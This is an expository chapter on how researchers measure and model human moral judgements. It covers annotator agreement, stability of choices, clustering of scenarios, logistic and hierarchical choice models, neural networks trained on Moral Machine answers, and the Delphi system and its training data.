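In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) measured disagreement among annotators while preparing 100 everyday dilemmas for a test of fairness in language models. In one, a teacher must decide whether to report a close friend for bullying students. Three annotators chose between two actions for each dilemma, and any two of them agreed 65% to 68% of the time.

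Two people who answer at random will also agree quite often, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if they picked answers at random in the proportions found in the whole dataset. Here the average observed agreement was 66% and chance agreement was about 50%. Kappa is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.50, or 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. After the annotators had read the consequences of each option, kappa rose only to 0.36.

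Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement. When the same annotators judged which option was better for the person described in the dilemma, kappa was 0.92. They understood the texts but disagreed about what to do. Three annotators are too few to show how a population divides, but if every dilemma were equally disputed, 66% agreement would correspond to a split of about 78 to 22, since 0.78² + 0.22² is about 0.66. A model giving one verdict per dilemma could then match at most about 78% of answers.

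### Asking the same person twice

A survey that asks each person once can't distinguish between two populations that could both produce a 70% share of "wrong" answers. In one, 70% of people always call the act wrong and 30% never do, so a model given the respondent's identity could be right every time. In the other, each person says "wrong" on seven occasions out of ten, so knowing the respondent wouldn't help at all.

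Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 of these choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise. The researchers measured stability by how often a person chose the patient they usually chose. In the larger study, with 52 participants in the analysis, stability was above 99% for three pairs chosen to be easy and between 86% and 88% for three controversial ones.

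These percentages understate how often two answers differ. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten counts as 80% stable, but two of those ten answers, picked at random, will differ 36% of the time.

In one controversial pair, 52.9% of answers favoured the first patient, but average stability, or how often each person made their own usual choice, was 86.4%. So people mainly disagreed with one another rather than choosing at random. A model that gave everyone the same verdict could match at most about 53% of the answers. Knowing each person's usual choice would raise that limit to about 86%.

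Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6% of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used data from all sessions and so contained less random error. Even for an artificial respondent that followed a fixed rule, the session models agreed only 88.6% of the time.

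On the controversial pairs, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes of mind. Participants were also less consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. This is a problem for training, because close cases are the most informative about how a person weighs one consideration against another, but a single answer is least reliable in those cases.

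Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with their 404 participants and found that people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Models trained on unstable participants' answers had error rates 5% to 16% higher than those trained on stable participants' answers. Some participants seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients over time, while others varied without a clear pattern.

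Some changes in a person's answers may be improvements. While explaining their views in interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a fact about a patient mattered, two of them about whether a patient's dependents should count. Researchers who average a person's answers over time would treat such a change as noise, but those who use only the latest answers could mistake tiredness for reflection. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal how or why people changed their minds, so researchers also need to ask for reasons.

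### Learning which circumstances change the verdict

People who disagree about an action in general may agree once they know the circumstances. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) used survey answers to try to learn which circumstances matter. The survey had 300 one-sentence scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and taking part in an illegal protest. The 101 participants, mostly Spanish and French, answered "Blame", "Neutral" or "Support". Each person judged 50 scenarios, so each scenario received about 17 answers.

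Their system, COMETH, first uses a language model to reduce each scenario to its core action, such as "to steal", and an algorithm to group scenarios with the same action. Within each action, it then clusters scenarios that have similar label distributions. Morlat and colleagues call these clusters moral contexts. COMETH compares each scenario's distribution P in turn with the distribution Q of every existing cluster, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over the three answers. If the smallest divergence is below 0.12, the scenario joins that cluster. Otherwise, it starts a new one. COMETH also merges clusters that become nearly identical.

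One scenario reads "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The answers were 17.6% "Blame", 23.5% "Neutral" and 58.8% "Support". The scenario belongs to the cluster with the closest shares, which were 8.1%, 33.2% and 58.7%, a divergence of about 0.06.

Up to this point, COMETH needs human answers for every scenario. To predict answers for new scenarios, it has a language model list features that the scenarios in a cluster share, such as "late at night" or "armed attacker", and mark which scenarios have them. COMETH learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a cluster, and outputs that cluster's most common answer. Anyone can inspect the weights and see, for example, that explicit consent to euthanasia points towards a cluster in which most people answered "Support".

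Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority answer about 60% of the time, against about 30% for the same three language models when asked directly. The advantage looks smaller in their appendix. The 30% appears to count unusable replies as wrong, and one of the smaller models often failed to return any of the three permitted words. The largest model, Qwen, always gave a usable reply and averaged about 45% alone and 59% within COMETH. Qwen did better alone than within COMETH on both kinds of lying and on illegal protest. The feature lists also seem to come from clusters that included the test scenarios, which would inflate COMETH's score.

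The clusters are less certain than they look. Morlat and colleagues chose the 0.12 threshold using artificial samples of 1,000 answers each, but their real scenarios have about 17 answers each. With so few answers, chance alone would push roughly one in eight scenarios past the threshold even if the underlying opinions were identical, although merging may correct some of these errors. K-means, a standard clustering method, produced fewer clusters for each of the six actions, and its clusters matched their scenarios' majority answers about as well. Morlat and colleagues accept this but argue that COMETH draws finer and more stable distinctions.

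### Predicting how people divide

COMETH learns from label distributions, but its main test checks only whether it predicts the majority answer. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues scored models on the distribution itself. They collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole, had a language model rewrite them to disguise their origin, and kept the 7.2% that it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They then asked ten language models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and measured the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" judgements.

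The average gap was 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a panel that combined several models. On dilemmas where people were almost evenly divided, the gaps were about 34 and 30 points, because the models tended to repeat one verdict, usually "acceptable". Always predicting an even split would have missed by no more than 10 points on those dilemmas. Since the dataset contains similar numbers of dilemmas at each level of consensus, that guess would have missed by about 25 points overall, so the GPT models predicted the size of the disagreement no better than it did.

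Telling the models to answer as forum members of a particular age and gender made the predictions slightly worse. Russo and colleagues improved the match with human judgements by 64.3% by giving the model values instead. They recorded which values people mentioned when explaining their verdicts on each topic. For each reply, they then drew a new set of values in those proportions and told the model to judge in light of them.

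Respondents may also be undecided, and a choice between two verdicts can't record this. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, fine-tuning language models on human choices brought their decisions closer to people's. The models also expressed indecision more often, but still not in the right cases. The paper suggests training models to match the full distribution of human choices instead of a single answer.

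## Training on dilemmas with fixed factors

When each option in a dilemma is a list of factors, a model can predict choices with a single weight per factor. Researchers using the Moral Machine answers usually start with this kind of model, then ask whether a neural network predicts better and, if so, what it has learned that the simple model leaves out.

### The logistic choice model

Suppose a respondent must choose which of two groups, A and B, to spare. The model adds up the differences between the groups, each multiplied by its weight:

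U = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Here A₁ is the amount of the first factor in group A, B₁ is the amount in group B, and w₁ is that factor's weight. The logistic function turns the total into a probability:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U))

A total of zero gives 50%, and large positive totals give close to 100%. This model is the one-layer network described earlier, with differences as its inputs, and the same correction rule fits its weights. It is also called logistic regression, the Bradley–Terry model or the rational choice model. One justification for the formula is that people value each group with some random error and spare the group they value more. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, note that errors with a Gumbel distribution produce exactly this curve, while normally distributed errors produce a slightly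 different one.

In an invented example, each human adds 0.6 to a group's total, a pet adds nothing, and crossing legally adds 0.9. If the choice is between a human crossing illegally and a pet crossing legally, U is 0.6 − 0.9, or −0.3, and the model spares the human only 43% of the time. Real respondents overwhelmingly spare the human. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes a car heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, with a cat crossing legally in the other lane. About 78% of respondents spared the woman, but a model of this kind predicted 41%.

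Changing the two weights doesn't solve the problem. To reach 77% in the invented example, the weight for a human would have to rise from 0.6 to 2.1. Because the same weight applies to the choice between two humans and one, the predicted share sparing the two would also rise, from 65% to 89%. If the weight for legality were changed instead, it would have to fall to −0.6, which is a preference for jaywalkers.

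An interaction term fixes the model by letting the effect of one factor depend on what else is in the dilemma. The new term equals 1 if group A is all human and group B is all pets, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 in every other dilemma. With a weight of 1.5, it raises U from −0.3 to 1.2, which gives the human a 77% predicted chance of being spared. The model's predictions for humans against humans do not change.

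Philosophers noticed this difficulty before such data existed. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites Kagan's 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy", which argues that the moral status of an act is not always a sum of separate contributions and that one feature's weight can depend on the others.

### Estimating individual and group weights together

A single set of weights treats all respondents alike. Estimating separate weights for each person is difficult because a Moral Machine session yields 13 answers and the model has about 20 weights. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's weights and their group's weights together.

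They first translated the characters and circumstances into 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor", so that an answer about a female doctor also carries information about women and about doctors. They then assumed that each person's weights come from a normal distribution centred on the group's weights:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

The matrix Σ records how much the weight on each feature varies across members of the group and which weights are correlated. Someone who places a high value on infants, for example, probably places a high value on pregnant women too, so the model can estimate the weight on pregnant women partly from that person's answers about infants.

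The group's distribution pulls estimates based on little evidence towards the group's average. Suppose the group's average weight for legality is 0.9 with a variance of 0.25, and one person's eight answers alone give an estimate of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.75. Averaging the two in inverse proportion to their variances gives 1.3. With more answers, the error variance would shrink and the estimate would move towards 2.5. The full model also estimates the group's weights, using every member's answers.

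Kim and colleagues tested their hierarchical model on the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly selected respondents. They fitted it to the first eight answers of between 4 and 128 people and predicted each person's other five. They compared it with three other models. Two used one set of weights for everybody, either on the characters or on the abstract features. The third fitted each person's weights separately, without using the rest of the group, so its accuracy did not improve as the sample grew, while the hierarchical model's accuracy kept rising. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the shared weights to modelling individuals, and its advantage over the separate weights to modelling the group. Even the largest sample contained only 1,024 training answers, so the test shows how well the model predicts from little data, but not how it would compare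 with a network trained on millions of answers.

Response times gave some independent support for the model, which had no access to them. Among 1,727 respondents in the United States, answers were faster when the model's probability was further from 50%.

### Training a network on millions of answers

The hierarchical model lets weights vary from person to person, but each person's total is still a plain sum. A network with several layers doesn't have this restriction. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. A unit can therefore learn to respond only to a combination, such as pets on the left and humans on the right. Later layers combine these units, so the network can build interaction terms that nobody specified.

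Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths trained such a network on 12.5 million answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. It predicted 77.4% of held-out answers, against 76.3% for the best logistic choice model. The network outperformed the choice model only with more than about 100,000 answers. On datasets the size of a large laboratory experiment, the choice model did better.

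Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) repeated the comparison with 15.2 million answers in a longer study, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, published in a journal in 2020. The network had 42 inputs: the number of each of the 20 characters on each side, the side the car was heading for, and the state of the crossing signal. It had three layers of 32 units and more than 3,000 weights, compared with 22 in the basic choice model. The researchers kept all the answers to each dilemma together when they divided the data, so neither model was trained on the test dilemmas.

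| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choice model, swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Choice model, characters only | 71.9% |
| Choice model, both (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| The same after four rounds of improvement | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Lookup table | 80.4% |

The lookup table predicts the most common answer to each dilemma. The same answers set its predictions and test them, so its score is not a held-out accuracy, and it is inflated when a dilemma has few answers. For example, with three answers from a population split 70 to 30, the table would match 79% of them on average, although the agreement ceiling is 70%. The ceiling for these dilemmas is therefore below the table's score of 80.4%, and the network may already be close to it.

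The network improved on the 22-weight model by only 1.2 percentage points, but it made it possible to find the kinds of dilemma where the simpler model failed. That model's errors were not spread evenly, and in some kinds of dilemma it predicted the opposite of what most people chose.

### Scientific regret minimization

A natural way to improve a simple model is to look at the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from people's answers, but in a large dataset many of these gaps are noise. If 100 people answer a dilemma on which the population is evenly split, the share choosing either option has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Among 10,000 such dilemmas, the observed share would differ from the true share by more than 15 points in about 27 through chance alone, and these dilemmas would be among those with the largest gaps.

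Agrawal and colleagues compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead. They call this scientific regret minimization, since it concentrates on errors that the simple model could have avoided. Let f be the true share of people choosing an option, y the observed share, g the simple model's prediction and n the network's prediction. If the noise in y has variance σ², the average squared gap between the answers and the simple model is

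E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ²

The first term on the right is the simple model's real error, and the noise adds to it. The gap between the network and the simple model is

E(n − g)² = E(f − g)² + 2E[(f − g)(n − f)] + E(n − f)²

The two extra terms depend on the network's error, n − f, which tends to shrink as the training data grow. Once the two terms add up to less than σ², the network is a better guide to the simple model's mistakes than the answers are. Nobody can check this condition directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it held once the network predicted better than the choice model.

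The researchers wanted to avoid making the choice model worse by fitting it to errors in the data. The largest gap between the model's predictions and the recorded answers is probably due to such an error. In that dilemma, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the humans. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, and in 44 similar dilemmas the observed share ranged from 11.3% to 25.5%. Chance could hardly shift 649 independent answers that far.

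The largest gaps between the choice model and the network all came from dilemmas in which a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally. In the model, the penalties for jaywalking and swerving together outweighed the difference in value between human and animal, as in the invented example. Agrawal and colleagues added a term for choices between humans and animals. Smaller gaps showed that people favoured the young over the old more strongly than the model predicted, so they added a term for that too. Both contrasts were among six that the Moral Machine's designers had deliberately varied, so the researchers added the other four and refitted the model, which raised its accuracy to 76.0%.

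They repeated the procedure three more times. The second round added contrasts such as pregnant women or doctors versus other people. The third and fourth combined the contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's direction, so that the model could, for example, treat jaywalking humans differently when the alternative was an animal. After the fourth round, the model was as accurate as the neural network.

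A standard automatic method did much worse. Agrawal and colleagues gave it the original factors and their two-way and three-way interactions, and it discarded terms whose weights were not clearly different from zero. Its accuracy stayed between 75.7% and 75.9%, below what they had reached after one round by hand. The method could not include contrasts such as "all humans on one side and all animals on the other", which depends on at least 20 inputs at once, because its interactions combined at most three.

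They describe the final model as entirely interpretable, but its roughly 210 weights are hard to read one at a time. For example, comparing only the weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) would miss the model's preference for humans over animals, which has a separate weight of 1.034. Anyone can trace how the model reached a prediction, which is not possible in any useful sense with the network, but understanding what the model implies about people still takes work.

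### Testing the patterns on new respondents

Repeatedly searching a dataset will turn up some accidental patterns. Agrawal and colleagues therefore chose three of their findings, registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site.

The improved model had needed an exception for criminals, because respondents favoured them over animals less strongly than they favoured other humans. In the new experiment, when the car was heading for a human crossing legally and the alternative was to hit a dog, 89% of participants saved an ordinary man and 65% saved a criminal. Participants also saved criminals less often than they saved homeless or old men, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

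The next prediction concerned children who cross illegally. If the value of each side is simply the sum of its characters' values, adding the same adult to both sides of a dilemma changes nothing. In the Moral Machine data, it did make a difference when the child's side was jaywalking. When the car was heading for that side, respondents saved a boy over an old man 64% of the time, but saved a boy and a man over an old man and a man only 52% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the law but hold an accompanying adult responsible. Three of the four predicted differences were significant in the experiment. However, the percentages in the preprint's supplement run in the opposite direction, perhaps because two column headings are swapped, so this is the least secure of the findings.

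Their last prediction was about crossings without a signal. When the car was heading for a woman and the alternative was a man, participants treated the missing signal as roughly halfway between legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for the man, they treated him much as if he were jaywalking, and saved him 14% of the time instead of the 25% expected at the halfway point. The same pattern held for athletes and overweight people. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people interpret the ambiguity in favour of whomever they already want to save.

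Finding such patterns required a large dataset and a researcher to read through lists of dilemmas. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements. They replaced the specially trained network with Centaur, a general model of human behaviour trained on many psychology experiments. They then gave the simple model's code and its avoidable errors to a language model, which rewrote the code. After five rounds, the best rewritten models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The task was to judge from experts' ratings which of two products was better, so it is not yet clear that the method works on moral dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues also relied on human inspection to keep out spurious patterns, so the automated method would need another safeguard against them.

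### Networks and Bayesian models on simulated respondents

The hierarchical model assumes that weights are normally distributed across a group. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, examined what happens when they are not. They simulated Moral Machine respondents with known weights drawn from one normal distribution and five skewed ones with the same averages and covariances. Each simulated person answered 13 dilemmas according to the logistic formula.

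The Bayesian model received the correct group averages and covariances, which was the best case for it, but it always assumed a normal distribution. It combined this information with eight of a person's answers to predict that person's other answers. A third method used only those eight answers. The network learned from up to 2,000 other simulated people and did not use the person's own answers.

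The network beat the Bayesian model when the weights were skewed, and the Bayesian model beat the method without group information in every population. Fine-tuning the network on a person's eight answers made no significant difference, so the network predicted the group's answers but missed how the individual differed from the group. Wiedeman and colleagues suggest combining a network for the group with a simpler method for the individual.

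The simulation isolates the effect of one wrong assumption, but it can't show whether real people's weights are skewed enough for the assumption to matter. The simulated people also added up factors without interactions, which removed the network's main advantage on real Moral Machine answers.

### When a network is worth its opacity

A neural network has little advantage in predicting one person's choices from a few hundred answers. Cousins and colleagues fitted separate models to each of 55 participants in the kidney studies described earlier. Logistic models averaged 90% and 89% accuracy in the two studies, and networks averaged 89% and 86%. Their own model reached 90% in both. It replaces each factor's fixed weight with a curve, so that a patient's first dependent can count for more than the second. It can also let one factor change the curve for another.

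The curves are useful even where accuracy barely changes, because they show rules that a network could learn but nobody could read from its weights. For one participant, the model showed that having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and that the years of life gained from a transplant mattered only for patients with no dependents. Its accuracy was 78%, against 76% for a logistic model that missed both patterns.

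Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, instead tried to find out how a network reaches its answers. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on Moral Machine answers. With 104,000 weights it reached 77.1% accuracy on held-out dilemmas, and a larger version reached 77.5%. Agrawal and colleagues used a different part of the data, but the similar scores suggest that extra complexity improves accuracy little here. By adding and removing characters, Goel and colleagues found that pregnant women and infants in strollers raised a group's chance of being spared the most and criminals lowered it the most. The same characters have the highest and lowest weights in Agrawal and colleagues' choice model, where they can be read directly without experiments. Goel and colleagues also identified 45 units that seemed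 to carry the moral ranking, but switching them off reduced the network's agreement with that ranking only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so most of the computation evidently happens elsewhere or has backups.

For structured dilemmas, a network is worth training when there are at least hundreds of thousands of answers and nobody knows which combinations of factors matter. It is most useful as a benchmark for a simpler model. Once the simpler model predicts equally well, accuracy is no longer a reason to let the network make decisions. If no simpler model predicts as well, the choice depends on the use. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for an online recommender system, but they argue that in kidney allocation, where there is no agreed correct answer to check the output against, people need to be able to examine how the model decides. Even a readable model won't satisfy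 every demand for justification. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* observes that people usually justify decisions to each other through discussion, which a fixed set of weights can't provide.

### Limits of choices between two options

Researchers still routinely use the logistic model. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one to the Moral Machine answers from each of 137 countries and uses the fitted models to study voting. But there are some moral views that no model trained on such answers would capture.

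Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that a person may care about a policy's overall pattern, such as whether self-driving cars disproportionately harm a protected group. No single dilemma can reveal this concern, because whether sparing one group is fair depends on whom the car spares in the other dilemmas. They prove that forced choices between two options can provide no information about some priorities of this kind, so a larger dataset or a better network wouldn't help. People may also have no answer, as when a car must hit either their mother or a thousand strangers. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

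A further limit is that somebody has to draw up the list of factors. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, generated one automatically for everyday dilemmas written in prose. They used one language model to turn each action into 4,096 numbers, far too many to weight from the 20 choices each participant made. They asked another for reasons to prefer each action in many pairs, then had it condense those reasons into ten factors, such as privacy and respect for tradition. A logistic choice model restricted to these factors was 8.1 percentage points more accurate on held-out choices than one restricted to ten random combinations of the numbers. Random combinations are a weak baseline, but the factors also did better than the ten combinations that captured the most variation between actions. Accuracy rose by another 4.5 points when participants could reject the model's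 guesses about their reasons. The factors come from a language model's account of why people choose as they do, so they may carry its biases, but participants can read them and object.

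## Training a language model on written situations

A choice model needs a list of factors to make a prediction. A sentence such as "Ignoring a phone call from my friend during working hours" doesn't include one, so a model that accepts any sentence has to learn from the words themselves. Jiang and colleagues built Delphi to do this by fine-tuning a large language model on 1.7 million short judgements. Delphi answers a typed description such as "helping a friend spread fake news" with a phrase such as "it's bad".

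### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains no new survey answers. Jiang and colleagues assembled it from existing datasets, which they converted into a single question-and-answer format. *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an earlier version of their paper, gives the counts:

| Source | Form in the Norm Bank | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | situations to judge | 971,620 |
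| Social Chemistry 101 | statements to accept or reject | 477,514 |
| Moral Stories | situations to judge | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | situations to judge | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | situations to judge | 20,948 |
| Scruples | pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 |

The Scruples pairs were a side task, on which Delphi chose the labelled action 77.8% of the time. The 2025 article leaves them out and treats the other four datasets as its sources.

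Social Bias Frames is a collection of online posts that annotators marked for offensiveness and implied stereotypes. The Norm Bank presents each post as an action, such as "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women", which has a negative label. Jiang and colleagues included these posts to counteract prejudice in the rest of the data, which was itself a value judgement.

The collection also covers manners and prudence. Jiang and colleagues kept both moral norms and social conventions, citing moral psychologists who argue that the two can't be coherently separated. Delphi therefore labels mixing bleach with ammonia "dangerous" and cleaning a toilet with a wedding dress "disgusting". Its accuracy partly measures how well it predicts verdicts on etiquette and safety.

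### One rule, six training examples

Social Chemistry 101 supplies about 87% of the Norm Bank. One of its rules of thumb says that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. A crowdworker wrote it in response to the situation "getting pissed with spontaneous change of plans". Templates turn the rule into several examples:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Change plans if there's a good reason | It's okay |
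| Can I change plans if there's a good reason? | It's okay |
| Change plans if there's a good reason, when [situation] | It's okay |
| Is changing plans if there's a good reason good, given [situation]? | It's okay |
| It's okay to change plans if there's a good reason | Yes, it's okay |
| It's wrong to change plans if there's a good reason | No, it's okay |

The first four rows come from *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. The last two use a template that the paper illustrates with a different rule, about turning down trips. To make the negated statement, software replaces the judgement with an opposite one, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" becomes "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". Jiang and colleagues also varied the grammar, punctuation and capital letters, using "eating pizza", "ate pizza" and "eat pizza" for the same act.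 They wanted Delphi's judgement to stay the same when only the wording changed.

The other sources went through similar templates. Each of the 12,000 Moral Stories has a moral and an immoral action. Each action appears alone, with the situation, and with the situation and the character's intention, and each of these versions is written as both a description and a question. That makes 12 examples per story, or 144,000 in all. The templates can produce strange English, such as "Is I used the food with permission a good behavior?"

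The Norm Bank therefore contains far fewer independent survey answers than its 1.7 million examples suggest. Social Chemistry 101's 292,000 rules yield about 1.45 million examples, or five per rule on average. The six examples above all repeat one crowdworker's opinion about changing plans. They help a network recognise the same question in different words, but they are not evidence that anyone else shares the opinion.

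Only 137 crowdworkers helped to produce those rules, averaging more than 2,000 each, so one person's habits could influence thousands of labels. Jiang and colleagues describe the Norm Bank's annotators as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Most situations in the Norm Bank have a single answer instead of a distribution of labels, so it is impossible to calculate an agreement ceiling from that dataset alone.

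Rewording also creates a risk for testing. If one version of a rule were in the training data and another in the test data, a model could do well from memory. This probably did not happen, because the data seem to have been divided by whole story. Moral Stories contributes 120,000 examples for training, 12,000 for validation (checking progress during training) and 12,000 for testing, which matches 10,000, 1,000 and 1,000 stories at 12 examples each. However, different workers may have written nearly identical rules, and some of these could still be in both the training and test data.

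### How Delphi produces an answer

Delphi has two main modes. In free-form mode, it takes a situation, or a question about one, and classifies the act as positive, discretionary or negative. "Discretionary" is a neutral class for acts that people are free to do or not. In yes/no mode, it takes a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", and classifies it as agree or disagree. In both modes Delphi also outputs a short phrase, such as "it is irresponsible" or "no, women can".

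The underlying model is T5, a language model from Google that reads text and writes text. Jiang and colleagues used the version with 11 billion weights. Since T5 can only write, they turned classification into a writing task. The correct output is a short string containing a number for the class and then the phrase, with tags around each. The model writes the string piece by piece, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

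p(answer | situation) = p(piece 1 | situation) × p(piece 2 | situation, piece 1) × …

Suppose the label is "It's wrong", and the model gives "It's" a probability of 0.9 and then "wrong" a probability of 0.5. The full answer has a probability of 0.45 and a loss of −ln 0.45, or 0.80. The loss is the same whether most of the remaining probability for the second word is on "bad" or on "fine", even though "It's bad" expresses nearly the same verdict as the label. Training therefore teaches the model the dataset's wording as well as its verdicts.

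Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi from UNICORN, a copy of T5 that a team including three of them had fine-tuned on six sets of common-sense questions. The extra fine-tuning made little difference. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports that a version trained directly from T5 scored 93.3% on two-class free-form questions, against 93.5% for Delphi, and both scored 98.0% on yes/no questions. Either T5 already had most of the common-sense knowledge needed, or few Norm Bank questions require such knowledge.

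Jiang and colleagues trained the model for 400,000 weight updates with 16 examples per update, or 6.4 million in total, so it went through the 1.39 million training examples between four and five times. They chose the batch size of 16 and a step size of 0.0001 after trying two batch sizes and five step sizes. Inputs could be up to 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and outputs up to 128. The researchers checked the model on the validation examples during training so that they could stop once it no longer improved. Four passes through the data took about 72 hours on Google's specialised processors.

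### What the 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time. The detailed results in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* show where this number comes from and include scores for GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, which the researchers tested with and without examples of correct answers in its input. All scores are percentages.

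| | Free-form, three classes | Free-form, two classes | Free-form, human rating | Yes/no, two classes | Yes/no, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 49.9 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 41.7 | 52.3 | – | 68.1 | – |
| Always the commonest class | 40.6 | 66.1 | – | 50.0 | – |

The headline figure is the average of the two human ratings, 91.2% and 94.3%. For 1,000 examples in each mode, three crowdworkers judged whether Delphi's phrase was a plausible judgement, and the majority view counted. Raters could approve a phrase that differed from the label, so this is not held-out accuracy in the strict sense. These scores come from the validation set, but the same average on the test set was almost identical, at 93.0%.

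The columns that compare Delphi's class with the label are closer to held-out accuracy, and their scores depend heavily on the number of classes. Delphi chose the right one of three classes 80.4% of the time. The score rose to 93.5% when Jiang and colleagues merged "positive" and "discretionary" into one class. They merged them because the boundary between the two is often unclear. For example, eating apples is good, but Delphi classifies it as discretionary because it has little moral significance.

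Merging the "positive" and "discretionary" classes removes only the confusions between them. It lowered Delphi's error rate from 19.6% to 6.5%, so these confusions made up two-thirds of its errors. Merging also makes guessing easier, since always choosing the most common class scores 66.1% with two classes and only 40.6% with three. Easier guessing doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Delphi closes 67% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score with three classes and 81% with two.

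The merged score suits a program that only has to avoid what people condemn. A program that has to tell a kind act from a merely permissible one needs the three-class distinction, where Delphi is wrong about one time in five.

Delphi's 98.0% score in yes/no mode may partly reflect how the statements were produced. Half of them are rules that people wrote, and the other half are negations made by software, such as "It is wrong to have people who love you in your life." People rarely write such sentences, so a network could learn to reject statements that sound unnatural without judging what they mean. Human raters approved 94.3% of the phrases, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain most of Delphi's success.

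### How much data, and what kind

To test how the size of the Norm Bank affects accuracy, the researchers trained a smaller T5 model on random portions of it. The model was 86.9% accurate with 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% accurate with all of it. A thousand times more data roughly halved the error rate, from 13.1% to 6.8%.

The model could hardly have learned everyday morality from 1,400 examples alone, so much of what it needed must have come from T5's earlier training. The model probably learned from the first examples how to express that knowledge in the Norm Bank's classes and phrases. The remaining data still helped, but most of it improved the score by only the last few points.

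Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of training without what they call compositional examples, which add circumstances to an act, as "speaking loudly in a library" does to "speaking". They identified these examples by words that usually introduce a circumstance, such as "after", "if" and "while". About 7% of the training data contained none of these words, and a model trained only on that portion reached 87.1%. A model trained on a random 1% of the data, which included both kinds, reached 89.7% with about a seventh as many examples.

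Jiang and colleagues conclude that complex examples matter more than quantity. The result supports this, but the model trained on the random sample may instead have done better because that sample resembled the test questions, which were also mostly compositional, more closely than the simple examples did.

### New situations with added circumstances

Held-out questions from the Norm Bank have the same sources and templates as the training data. For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of their own, starting from simple acts and adding or changing circumstances. Delphi's answers to these variations are often sensible:

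- Mowing the lawn late at night is "rude", but "okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere.
- Speaking loudly in a library is "okay" because it is on fire, but "rude" because you lied to others that it is on fire.
- Driving a friend to the airport in the morning is "helpful", but "you shouldn't" if you were drunk last night.

No single word decides these cases. Both library examples mention a fire, and only the lie separates them.

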